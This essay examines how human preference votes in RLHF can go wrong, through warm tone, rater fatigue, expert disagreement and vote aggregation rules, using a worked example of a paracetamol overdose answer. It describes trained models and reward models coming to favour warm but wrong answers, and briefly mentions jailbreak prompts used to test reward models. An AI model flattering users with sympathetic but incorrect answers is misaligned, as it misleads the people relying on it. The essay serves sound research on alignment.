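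When the chatbot was wrong, the odds of people agreeing with it were about twice as high if it was warm than if it was neutral (a difference of 0.72 in log-odds, p = 0.03). If 40% of people would accept a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot, about 58% would accept it from the warm one. The estimated effect for correct answers was almost as large (0.66), though it narrowly missed statistical significance, so people may agree more with a friendly chatbot whether it is right or wrong.

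The evidence for harm is also less certain than the doubled odds suggest. Warmth had no significant effect on how often people chose the right answer when the chatbot was wrong, perhaps because some who rejected its answer picked another wrong one. The analysis adjusted for how difficult participants thought each question was for the chatbot, but they reported this after reading its answer. Warmth could have changed their opinion, so the adjustment might distort the estimate.

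Tone could change which answer wins a vote even if it has only a modest effect on how many raters notice an error. In the earlier example, A and B tie when 37.5% of raters spot the overdose. If A's sympathetic opening lowered the share who spot it from 40% to 30%, A would go from losing with 48% of the votes to winning with 56%.

A separate concern is that training a model to be warm might make it less accurate. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) found in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that training on the same conversations without the added warmth often reduced accuracy just as much.

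### From a feeling to a vote

The apology study comes closest to showing that tone alone can change a preference comparison. After each of the chatbot's mistakes, participants chose between two apologies, each followed by the same correction. Overall, they tended to prefer an empathetic apology, which acknowledged the trouble caused, to a bare "I'm sorry". Apologies that explained the mistake did best overall, but participants preferred the empathetic one after the biased advice, where some took the explanation as an excuse. They had no clear preference after the invented article.

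Together with Yazan and colleagues' experiment, this shows that tone can change how people vote between equally accurate replies and can probably raise agreement with a wrong answer. Neither experiment offered raters a choice between a warm wrong answer and a curt correct one, so it is still an inference that they would choose the wrong one because of its warmth. Wu and Aji's crowd workers preferred some wrong answers to correct ones, but those answers differed in length rather than warmth.

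The link from dread or anger to training data is more speculative. People report different feelings about different mistakes, and a rater upset by an answer seems likely to vote against it. But none of these experiments tested whether feelings about a particular mistake affect preference comparisons, let alone a trained model. They also didn't test whether domain experts resist a warm tone better than lay raters.

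### The rater's own state

Raters also bring feelings to work that are unrelated to the answers they judge. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that stressful or distressing working conditions could change which answers raters reward. A rater who spent the morning labeling violent messages might find A's sympathy unusually appealing in the afternoon.

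One version of the Bradley-Terry formula lets the reward for each answer depend on the rater's state, so a rested rater and a distressed one can have different probabilities of choosing answer B over answer A. The reward model learns from the average of these probabilities, weighted by the share of votes cast in each state. Suppose rested raters put B half a point ahead, so 62% of them choose it, while distressed raters put A half a point ahead, so 38% of them choose B. If distressed raters cast 30% of the votes, B gets 0.7 × 0.62 + 0.3 × 0.38, or about 55% of the total. The reward model would then learn that B leads by 0.2 points instead of 0.5. If distressed raters cast 60% of the votes, it would learn to score A higher than B.

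Moods that push raters in different directions mostly average out over many votes, but the effect of a shared pressure, such as an exhausting schedule, might not. Collecting more votes under the same conditions would only make the estimate of the distorted average more precise. Shared conditions also correlate raters' errors, so each extra vote adds less information. If the errors of 100 raters have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, their average is only about as precise as that of nine independent raters. Agreement statistics might not reveal the problem, because raters in the same state may agree with one another.

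No one has measured the size of this effect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, and they acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling rather than preference comparisons. Strain could still affect preference comparisons if the people making them also do moderation or safety labeling, or if the comparisons themselves include distressing material.

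They plan in part to look for signs in the output of public models, such as strong emotional validation before any advice. That would be weak evidence by itself, since users' thumbs-up votes or a developer's instructions could produce the same style. Asking the same raters to repeat a comparison when rested and when tired would give more direct evidence. Existing datasets are a poor substitute because they often record when a rater voted, but rarely what the rater had seen that day or how long they had worked without a break.

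## When experts disagree or are wrong

A paediatrician can reject a 300-milligram dose of paracetamol because a simple calculation gives the correct dose. Many questions people ask chatbots cannot be answered by such a calculation, and the experts a developer hires to judge the answers may disagree. Experts can also agree and be wrong, especially when they check a system that performs better than they do.

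### Four causes of disagreement

Suppose a chatbot gives the parent the correct dose and adds that the toddler should see a doctor if the fever lasts another two days. One paediatrician rates this answer safe and another rates it unsafe. There are at least four possible causes:

- Noise: one of them was tired or undecided, and might give the opposite rating tomorrow.
- Missing information: the parent didn't mention whether the toddler is drinking, so one paediatrician pictures a child who is and the other pictures a child who isn't.
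- Different values: they agree on the chance of a serious infection, but one minds an unnecessary hospital visit more than the other does.
- Different theories: one thinks a stronger warning would make the parent act, while the other thinks it would make the parent stop reading.

More ratings reduce noise, and a fuller description of the child can fill in missing information. Researchers could settle the dispute about warnings by testing both versions with parents. But two paediatricians with different values might still vote differently even if they knew everything about the child and about parents.

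### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested how far experts agree about mental health advice. They had GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answer 90 invented messages from people with problems such as depression, psychosis and addiction. Three certified psychiatrists practised together with the scoring guide for 90 minutes. Each then scored all 360 answers on eight factors, without knowing which model had written which. Together they produced 1,080 annotations of eight scores each.

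The table gives each psychiatrist's average score from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and the intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single rater. On the two harm factors, 5 means no foreseeable harm.

| Factor | A | B | C | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 |
| Likelihood of harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.161 |
| Severity of harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 |
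| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 0.204 |
| Empathy and validation | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 |
| Relevance | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 0.256 |
| Practical next steps | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 0.274 |
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 |

By a common rule of thumb, an ICC below 0.40 is poor. But an ICC can be low partly because the answers being rated are similar in quality. If nearly every answer deserves a 4 or a 5, raters who never differ by more than a point can still have an ICC near zero. The psychiatrists' scores were typically about half a point from their shared average, which is less disagreement than an ICC of 0.1 or 0.2 might suggest.

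The psychiatrists disagreed most about boundaries, meaning how clearly an answer explains the chatbot's limits and recommends professional help. Krippendorff's alpha for this factor was −0.203, worse than chance. Psychiatrist C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, while A's scores were spread across 3, 4 and 5. Alpha compares the gap between two scores for the same answer with the gap between two scores drawn at random from all of them. Two scores for the same answer always come from different psychiatrists, whereas two random scores sometimes both come from C and match. A steady difference in strictness can therefore push alpha below zero even if A and C favor the same answers. The small positive ICC suggests that their rankings were, if anything, slightly similar.

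If one expert consistently scores answers lower than another, the difference matters less in a preference comparison, because it applies to both answers and cancels out, as a fixed penalty for AI would. But C gave almost every answer the same score for boundaries, so C would rarely choose between two answers on that basis and would usually decide on other factors. The psychiatrists didn't make preference comparisons, so we don't know how often they would have chosen different answers.

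Jafari and colleagues report that psychiatrists disagreed most about answers on suicide and self-harm, although the paper's figures show slightly more disagreement about hallucinations. Scores differed from the psychiatrists' shared average by a mean of 0.602 points for hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Seven of the ten most disputed answers concerned suicide or self-harm. The psychiatrists were less consistent on suicide, where a bad answer can be fatal, than on ADHD. The difference is modest on a five-point scale but unlikely to be chance (p = 0.02).

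In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described three outlooks. Psychiatrist A put safety first, asked of each answer, "could this hurt someone?", and generally passed those that couldn't. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether an answer would lead the person to seek help, and considered a safe but cold reply a failure because the person might close the chat. Psychiatrist C emphasized the user's culture and circumstances. C wanted the chatbot to state outright that it was an AI and not a professional, since it can't know how isolated a user is or whom they can turn to. Psychiatrist A, by contrast, thought it was enough for the chatbot to recommend professional help and not pose as therapy.

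These outlooks combine values with theories. B believes that cold answers drive people away, and researchers could test this by tracking what users do next. Evidence alone can't settle whether a chatbot owes every user a disclaimer. Missing information also contributed to the disagreement. B pointed out that raters have to imagine who will receive the answer and may imagine different people.

Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training or discussion would resolve such differences. On boundaries, though, some of the disagreement may come from the scoring guide. It describes a 2 as having no disclaimer and a 4 as clearly stating the chatbot's role, so C may have followed the wording more literally than A. A clearer guide could bring their scores together even if they still disagreed about whether the disclaimer was worth having.

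C's harm scores were 4.73 and 4.78 on a scale where 5 means no harm, so C saw the least danger of the three, unless C misread the scale. The paper instead treats these scores as the highest estimates of harm and as part of a consistently strict outlook. C seems to have been strict about disclaimers and empathy but lenient about harm.

Three raters are enough to show that qualified psychiatrists using the same guide can disagree this much, but not how common such disagreement is, especially since all three trained in the United States. Only one person held each outlook, so we can't separate the outlook's effect from that person's scoring habits. The 360 answers make the figures more precise for these three people but not for psychiatrists in general. The psychiatrists scored each answer only once, so the study can't measure how much of the disagreement was noise. They explained their reasoning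 after scoring, and may have made their scores sound more principled than they were.

### Why other clinicians appear to agree more

Physicians working for OpenAI agreed more often on simpler questions. HealthBench, the company's 2025 test of medical answers, includes physicians' judgments of whether an answer met a written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these yes-or-no judgments from 186 physicians. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases, though 94% of cases had only two physicians. The paper also cites OpenAI's own analysis, which put agreement between physicians at 55% to 75%.

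OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) covers the same subject as the psychiatrists' study. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers involving serious mental health situations. They agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable.

These percentages can't be compared directly with an ICC of 0.1 or 0.3. A yes-or-no question hides differences of degree, since psychiatrists who would score an answer 4 and 5 might both call it desirable. The percentages also include agreement by chance. In HealthBench, physicians judged that the answer met the criterion 77% of the time. Two physicians who answered at random in that proportion would agree about 65% of the time. If we treat every case as judged by two physicians, unanimity on 77.5% of cases gives a kappa of only about 0.36.

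OpenAI doesn't report how many of the mental health answers the experts considered desirable. If they considered half desirable, 74% agreement would give a kappa of 0.48. If they considered 80% desirable, it would give a kappa of 0.19. The clinicians may therefore have agreed quite well or only slightly better than chance.

In HealthBench, how strict each physician was overall explained 2.4% of the variation in judgments, and the choice of criterion explained 15.8%. The remaining 82% came from physicians reacting differently to particular cases and from noise. No physician judged the same case twice, so we can't tell how much came from each. Noise could be large. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who looked again at biopsies with atypia (abnormal but not clearly cancerous cells) repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

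For some of the questions, a separate group process among physicians had recorded whether the answer was uncertain and why. Physicians then split on these shares of cases:

| Type of question | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Medicine itself is uncertain | 13.4% |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 28.0% |

Physicians disagreed no more than usual when medicine had no settled answer, perhaps because they could agree that the chatbot should admit this. They disagreed about twice as often when the question left out details. A developer could reduce some disagreement by giving raters more details about the patient. But these categories explained only about 3% of the variation, so most of the disagreement would probably remain. It might be better to train the chatbot to ask for the missing details, since real users will often leave them out.

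### Whether experts have more correct taste

Taste is a harder case, because no later test result can show that a reader was wrong. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked writers from leading Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programs in the US to imitate 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in excerpts of up to 450 words. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same task. Readers then compared unlabeled pairs of excerpts, one human and one AI, and chose which was closer to the author's style and which was better written. The readers were 28 of the MFA-trained writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated members of the public.

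The researchers also fine-tuned ChatGPT, meaning that they trained it further, on the complete works of each of 30 authors. These are the shares of comparisons in which readers chose the AI excerpt:

| AI excerpt | Question | MFA-trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | Closer to the style | 29% | 51% |
| Prompted only | Better written | 27% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned | Closer to the style | 74% | 80% |
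| Fine-tuned | Better written | 58% | 70% |

The percentages for prompted excerpts are converted from the paper's odds ratios, which can make the preferences look stronger than they were. The paper divides the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one, which gives the square of the ordinary odds. For writing quality, the experts' odds ratio was 0.13, so the ordinary odds were its square root, 0.36. This means experts chose the AI excerpt about 27% of the time, whereas ordinary odds of 0.13 would mean a preference of about eight to one for human writing. The same conversion reproduces the percentages that the paper gives for fine-tuned excerpts.

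Fine-tuning raised the AI's share of preferences for writing quality by 31 percentage points among experts and 13 among general readers. The two groups had disagreed about whether the AI or the human writers wrote better, but both preferred the AI after fine-tuning. An automatic detector flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts as AI-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, experts were much less likely to choose excerpts that the detector scored as more machine-like, while general readers didn't penalize them.

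Clichés and other measurable habits of style explained only about 16% of this effect among experts. The experts may also have recognized AI writing and disliked it for that reason, as physicians seem to do with AI advice. Their change of mind doesn't rule this out, because fine-tuning may have made the writing better, harder to recognize as AI, or both.

The experts agreed with one another about the quality of the prompted excerpts far more than the general readers did, with a kappa of 0.41 compared with 0.08. This suggests that the experts were responding to the same features, but similar training could produce that agreement even if their standards were no better than the general readers'.

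Expertise has a clearer advantage in judging style than quality, because someone who knows Han Kang's novels can compare an imitation with them. For quality, the value of expertise depends on what the judgment is for. If a developer wants to know which excerpt the public would enjoy, general readers' votes are better evidence, and the experts predicted those votes badly for the prompted excerpts. If the developer wants writing that will still seem fresh after 300 pages, experts might be better judges, but short excerpts can't test this. If the developer only asks which excerpt is better, each reader has to decide what "better" means.

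### When physicians share a mistake

When experts make the same mistake, developers see no disagreement to suggest that the question may be unsettled. In two experiments reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked physicians to decide whether to treat each of 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. They told the physicians that an AI had classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. After each decision, the physician saw whether the patient recovered.

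The labels were wrong, because the drug worked equally well for both groups. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients recovered and 20% of untreated ones did. In the second, 70% recovered with or without treatment, so the drug was useless. At the end, the physicians rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100:

| | Effective drug | Useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
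| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

The labels also affected what evidence the physicians saw. In the second experiment, the average physician treated about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and would have seen about 16 of them recover. Those recoveries look impressive without a comparison to untreated patients, and this group had only six or seven. But the average physician also left about 19 "less sensitive" patients untreated, and would have seen about 13 of them recover. The physicians therefore had evidence that patients did just as well without the drug, but they still rated it as moderately effective.

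Following the labels may have been sensible at first, because the physicians knew nothing about the disease, hadn't been told that the AI was untested, and usually have good reason to follow an established classification. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the effectiveness ratings should still have reflected the recoveries the physicians had just seen. The experiments don't show that an AI's label is more persuasive than a person's, because no group received the same labels from a person. The researchers had also found the same pattern in an earlier study of lay people, where the instructions didn't describe the classification as AI-based.

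People who rate chatbot answers usually get even less feedback, because nobody tells them whether the toddler recovered. Experience at rating may therefore do little to correct a mistaken belief, and hiring more experts who share it wouldn't help either.

### Judging a system that outperforms the judge

Experts face a different problem when a system outperforms them at the task they are judging. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents MAI-DxO, a system that asks questions about a patient, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as results arrive. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), it correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians got 36% right with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system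 scored 80% and physicians 47%. The physicians worked alone, so a team of specialists might have done better.

The researchers could measure this because the journal had published the correct diagnoses. In an earlier version of the test, described in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an AI judge compared each proposed diagnosis with the published one and scored it from 1 to 5, using a guide written by physicians. A score of 4 or more counted as correct because treatment would stay largely the same.

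To check the AI judge, physicians graded 56 of the system's diagnoses and 56 from human doctors. Their agreement with the judge, measured by kappa, was 0.70 for the system's diagnoses and 0.87 for the human ones. They disagreed with the judge on only five diagnoses, and in four of those they thought it had been too strict. Checking a diagnosis against an answer key takes much less skill than solving the case, so people can grade a system that is better at diagnosis than they are.

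Without an answer key, the gap in skill matters much more. Suppose a physician diagnoses each case independently, with references, and rejects any diagnosis from the system that doesn't match. Assume also that the system and the physician make their errors independently and never reach the same wrong diagnosis. In 100 cases, the system is right in 83, and the physician is also right in about 30 of those. The physician accepts these 30 and rejects the other 70, of which 53 were correct. Training the system on these verdicts would steer it toward diagnoses that the physician could have made alone.

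Real physicians would probably do better than this, because it can be easier to check a diagnosis than to think of it. Once the system suggests a rare infection, a physician who would never have considered it may recognize that it fits the symptoms, or order a test that confirms it. But a physician who always deferred to the system would accept all 17 of its wrong diagnoses. Real physicians might fall in between, since they sometimes give up a right answer for a model's wrong one.

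Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will use MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. When the two differ, the researchers can't assume the physician is right. They may have to wait for a biopsy, or for the illness to run its course, to find out which diagnosis was correct.

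## How a mixed pool's votes become a reward and a behaviour

When experts and lay raters judge the same answers, their votes usually go into one training set, and the reward model's input doesn't include who cast each vote. The share of experts in the pool can therefore determine which answer the trained model gives. The two answers about paracetamol illustrate this, using numbers that are all invented, including those for larger panels and extra answers.

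### From two kinds of rater to one vote

Suppose that a rater who notices the wrong dose in answer A values that answer 4 points less on the reward scale of the Bradley-Terry formula. Lay raters notice it 10% of the time and experts 90%. Answer B is correct but blunt, which lowers its value by 1.5 points for lay raters and 0.5 for experts. The answers are otherwise equally good.

A lay rater who notices the dose puts B ahead by 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 points, and the formula gives a 92.41% chance of a vote for B. A lay rater who misses it puts B behind by 1.5 points, and the chance falls to 18.24%. The average for lay raters is

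0.1 × 0.9241 + 0.9 × 0.1824 = 0.257

The same calculation for experts gives

0.9 × 0.9707 + 0.1 × 0.3775 = 0.911

If experts cast a share e of the votes, the whole pool's chance of choosing B is

P(vote for B) = 0.257 + 0.655e

This reaches one half when e is about 37%. With fewer experts than that, most votes go to the overdose, even though nine experts in ten vote against it.

Other changes could let B win with fewer experts. If showing lay raters a dosing table raised the share who notice the error from 10% to 30%, B would need only 19% experts to win. Rewriting B more kindly could help even more. If its tone cost it only 0.5 points with lay raters, as it does with experts, 13% would be enough, though lay raters would still miss the error 90% of the time.

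The reward model learns the gap in reward that best predicts these votes, which is the logarithm of the odds:

gap = ln(P / (1 − P))

With 10% experts, P is 0.32 and the gap is −0.74, so A scores higher. With 50% experts, P is 0.58 and the gap is +0.34, so B scores higher. Neither gap matches any individual rater's opinion. A lay rater puts B either 2.5 points ahead of A or 1.5 behind, and an expert puts it either 3.5 ahead or 0.5 behind, but the reward model has a single gap for all of them.

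### How training enlarges a small gap

Training doesn't simply reproduce the vote. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward to stop the language model drifting too far from where it started. The penalty grows as the model's probabilities move away from their starting values, and a constant, β, sets how much it counts. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the solution for a model that balances reward and penalty perfectly. It multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(reward / β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. (Their survey defines β as the reciprocal of the constant used here.) Dividing B's new probability by A's gives

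new odds of B = old odds of B × exp(gap / β)

Suppose the model starts out equally likely to write A or B, writes nothing else, and β is 0.1:

| Experts in the pool | Votes for B | Learned gap | B after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32% | −0.74 | 0.06% |
| 20% | 39% | −0.46 | 1.0% |
| 30% | 45% | −0.19 | 13% |
| 40% | 52% | +0.07 | 68% |
| 50% | 58% | +0.34 | 96.7% |

Raising the share of experts from 30% to 40% increases the correct answer's share of the vote by less than seven percentage points, but parents would get the correct dose 68% of the time instead of 13%. When experts make up 10% of the pool, almost a third of the votes favor the correct answer, but the trained model gives it only about once in 1,700 replies.

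If β were 1, the trained model would write B exactly as often as raters chose it. A heavier penalty therefore preserves more of a minority's influence, but it also reduces the majority's influence where the majority is right. The result also depends on the starting odds. If the model initially wrote the warm answer nine times out of ten, a pool with 50% experts would raise B's share to only 77%.

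Real training falls short of this solution because the model can write many other answers and the developer stops training before the optimum. DPO skips the reward model but has the same ideal solution, so it doesn't avoid the amplification. The exact percentages matter less than how steeply they change around an even vote.

### How often votes are split

Close or divided votes are common. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual votes behind two datasets that had previously been released only with combined votes. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored both answers in each of about 12,000 pairs. The researchers counted a pair as diverging when raters disagreed about which answer was better, unless all of them saw a tie or only a slight difference. Preferences diverged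 on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. On 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, some raters thought one answer was significantly better while others thought the other answer was significantly better.

Most of these disagreements did not involve a missed mistake. In the samples of diverging pairs that the researchers examined, the most common cause was length, which contributed to 38% of disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Errors contributed to 14% and 24%, respectively. If the samples are typical, raters disagreed over a pair containing a relevant error in about 5% to 6% of all comparisons. This figure excludes errors that every rater missed, since those produce no disagreement.

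According to the Bradley-Terry formula, a nearly even vote should produce a small gap in reward. But the reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained often gave divided pairs gaps much like those for pairs on which raters agreed, even when the training data included every vote. When the researchers tested whether a small gap could identify pairs with strongly diverging preferences, the models scored 0.44 to 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

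A reward model can't store a separate score for every answer, so it works out scores from features that many answers share. If sympathetic answers win thousands of comparisons about homework and breakups, the model may score sympathy highly in an answer about paracetamol, whatever the raters of that answer thought. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that this can override even a unanimous vote. If a reward model simply adds up weighted features, the version that best fits all the comparisons can score answer A above answer B even when every rater prefers B. The proof doesn't show how often this happens. It suggests that having experts rate only the medical questions might not fully protect those answers from what the model learned from other topics.

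Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. On MultiPref, this raised the score for identifying pairs that divided raters to 0.615 without making the model worse at predicting which answer raters preferred. The signal is still weak, but a developer could use it to decide which pairs to send to a specialist.

### Taking a majority vote first

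Many developers have several people judge each pair and fit the reward model only to the majority's choice, hoping to remove careless votes. The mathematical case for this goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that if voters are independent and each is more likely than not to be right, a majority is more likely to be right than any one of them. As the number of voters grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty. If each voter is more likely to be wrong, that chance approaches zero.

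For a panel of three, the majority is right when all three voters are right or exactly two are, which has probability 3p² − 2p³ if p is each voter's chance. With 20% experts in the pool, p is 0.39 and a majority of three chooses B only 33% of the time. These are the figures for larger panels drawn at random from the same pool:

| Raters per pair | Majority chooses B, 20% experts | Majority chooses B, 50% experts |
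|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 58% |
| 3 | 33% | 62% |
| 5 | 30% | 65% |
| 101 | about 1% | about 96% |

If a developer responded to doubts about quality by paying for more votes from the 20% pool, the training data would get worse. But the records would look more reliable, because large panels would keep giving the same verdict.

Majority voting also changes the reward. With 20% experts and panels of three, it widens the learned reward gap from −0.46 to −0.69, which lowers B's share after training from 1% to 0.1% when β is 0.1. Because it discards the vote count, a three-to-two decision by a panel of five enters the training data the same way as a unanimous one.

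Condorcet assumed that voters make their errors independently, which is rarely completely true of raters. Those who find the same opening sentence reassuring tend to miss the same dosing error. Shared errors reduce both the benefit of a large panel when raters are usually right and the harm when they are usually wrong, but they don't turn a wrong majority into a right one.

### When there are more than two answers

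With only two answers, the reward model ranks the one with more votes higher. Adding a third answer can reverse the order of the first two, because of how the fitting procedure combines the votes of people who disagree.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a vote but isn't in the reward model's input, such as whether the rater is a paediatrician or whether they noticed the dose. They proved that when there is hidden context, a fitted Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by a voting rule called Borda count. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of winning a comparison with another answer from the set.

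Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Raising one answer's reward slightly changes the total penalty for wrong predictions in proportion to the difference between the answer's predicted and actual win rates, each averaged over its rivals. At the best fit, no small change reduces the penalty, so the two averages must be equal. The actual average is the Borda count. The predicted average rises with the answer's reward, so the answer with the higher Borda count must have the higher reward. The proof assumes unlimited votes and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

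Suppose 60% of raters notice the overdose and prefer B to A. The developer then adds answer C, a clumsier version of A with the same wrong dose, and has raters compare all three pairs equally often. Those who noticed the overdose rank the answers B, A, C. The other 40% rank them A, C, B because they prefer even a clumsy sympathetic answer to a blunt one.

| Answer | Share of votes against the other two | Borda count |
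|---|---|---|
| A (warm, wrong dose) | 40% against B, 100% against C | 0.7 |
| B (blunt, correct) | 60% against A, 60% against C | 0.6 |
| C (clumsy, wrong dose) | 0% against A, 40% against B | 0.2 |

B beats each rival head to head, yet the reward model scores A about 0.31 points higher. With β at 0.1, if A and B start out equally likely, the trained model would write A about 21 times for every B. Without C, it would have written B about 58 times for every A. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures that RLHF inherits from Borda's rule. It also notes that elections have a fixed list of candidates, while RLHF draws answers from a vast range of possible texts, and the model producing them changes as the developer collects votes.

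A language model that tends toward warm answers will give raters many near-copies of A to compare and few of B. Which answer wins may then depend partly on how many versions of each the model wrote. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbors, but the developer has to decide how to measure closeness. A measure based on wording could rate two replies as almost identical when they differ only in the dose.

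Taking the majority vote on each pair first would solve the problem in this example. Answers would then be ranked by how many head-to-head contests they win, which is known as Copeland's rule. B wins two, A one and C none. Nash learning from human feedback drops the single score and trains the model to win at least half of its direct comparisons against any rival. That would also favor B here. But both methods still depend on who is voting. In the pool with 20% experts, A beats B head to head, so both would favor the overdose too.

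Under Borda's rule, raters can also gain by misreporting. If the 60% who noticed the overdose falsely said that C was better than A, A's count would drop to 0.4 and C's would rise to 0.5, so B would win with 0.6. These raters would need to know how the developer combines votes and which answers are in the set, so this is more plausible for an organized group than for crowd workers acting separately.

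### What a vote leaves out

A vote doesn't record how strongly the rater feels. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college in the United States. Training on their votes teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. This saves most students a little reading, but poorer students lose information that could decide whether they can afford to go. Averaging how much the information is worth to each student, instead of counting votes, could favor keeping it.

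A paediatrician's strong objection to the overdose gets lost in the same way. The researchers also proved that no method can always recover the average strength of preference from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They caution against giving more weight to strong feelings, because the people with the most extreme preferences could then steer the model.

An even split between A and B could mean that everyone is nearly indifferent or that two camps feel strongly. One comparison from each rater can't distinguish these cases, but according to Halpern and colleagues, two can, under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured. The time a rater takes to decide may also indicate how strongly they feel.

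Hidden context can come from the instructions as well as from the raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on an Anthropic dataset in which raters judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The reward model trained only on the harmlessness votes scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 4% of these prompts, compared with 25% for the model trained on both kinds of vote. A version that predicted a range of scores and used the low end of the range to rate each answer reduced this to 13%, and was only slightly worse at judging helpfulness. The same approach might penalize an answer that most raters like and a few consider dangerous, if the model can learn to recognize such answers.

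### Estimating who is reliable

If some raters know more than others, a developer could give their votes more weight. It is harder to work out who they are without knowing the right answers. The standard approach dates from a 1979 paper by Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene, and it uses agreement between raters:

1. Guess which answer in each pair is better, for instance by majority vote.
2. Estimate each rater's reliability from how often they agree with those guesses.
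3. Recount the votes, giving more weight to reliable raters, and update the guesses.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

In the simplest version, each rater has a single probability c of being right, and their vote adds ln(c / (1 − c)) to the log-odds of the answer they chose. A rater who is right 90% of the time adds 2.2, one who is right 60% of the time adds 0.4, and one who guesses adds nothing. If c is below one half, the amount added is negative, so the vote counts as evidence for the other answer.

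Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied a fuller version to MultiPref, whose 227 raters include both ordinary annotators and domain experts. They estimated how likely each rater was to vote for either answer or call a tie, given which of the three was correct. This can distinguish raters who often choose the wrong answer from those who call ties to avoid choosing. The average reliability was 0.646, and the lowest scores came mainly from people who had judged too few pairs for a stable estimate. The method classed 29% of pairs as ties, up from 12% with equal votes, and dropped them from training. It also gave less weight to pairs on which reliable raters disagreed. Models trained this way mostly did better on two chatbot benchmarks, but the method could drop or give less weight to pairs on which experts and lay raters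 disagree.

Other methods estimate each person's reliability while training the language model. *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) treats each label as a mixture of the model's prediction and a random guess. The more closely a person's labels follow what the model is learning, the larger the share of them it attributes to knowledge rather than guessing. It doesn't need several people to label the same item, because it compares people through the model. *REALM* covers questions with a fixed set of possible labels, so it would need adapting for preference comparisons.

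Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, do something similar for preference comparisons. They calculate the probability that each vote is correct by combining the rater's estimated reliability with the current model's opinion. Suppose an expert with a reliability of 0.8 votes for B. While the model considers A and B equally likely to be better, the vote has an 80% chance of being right. If training on other people's votes has lowered the model's estimate for B to 10%, the chance becomes

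(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.31

The expert's vote then trains the model more towards preferring A than towards preferring B. The method also lowers its estimate of the expert's reliability, which it sets to the average of these probabilities over all the expert's votes. Cao and colleagues proved that the procedure finds each rater's true reliability, but only for a model whose predictions already match the true preferences. A model that has learned the lay raters' mistake doesn't meet that condition.

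### How an expert minority comes to look unreliable

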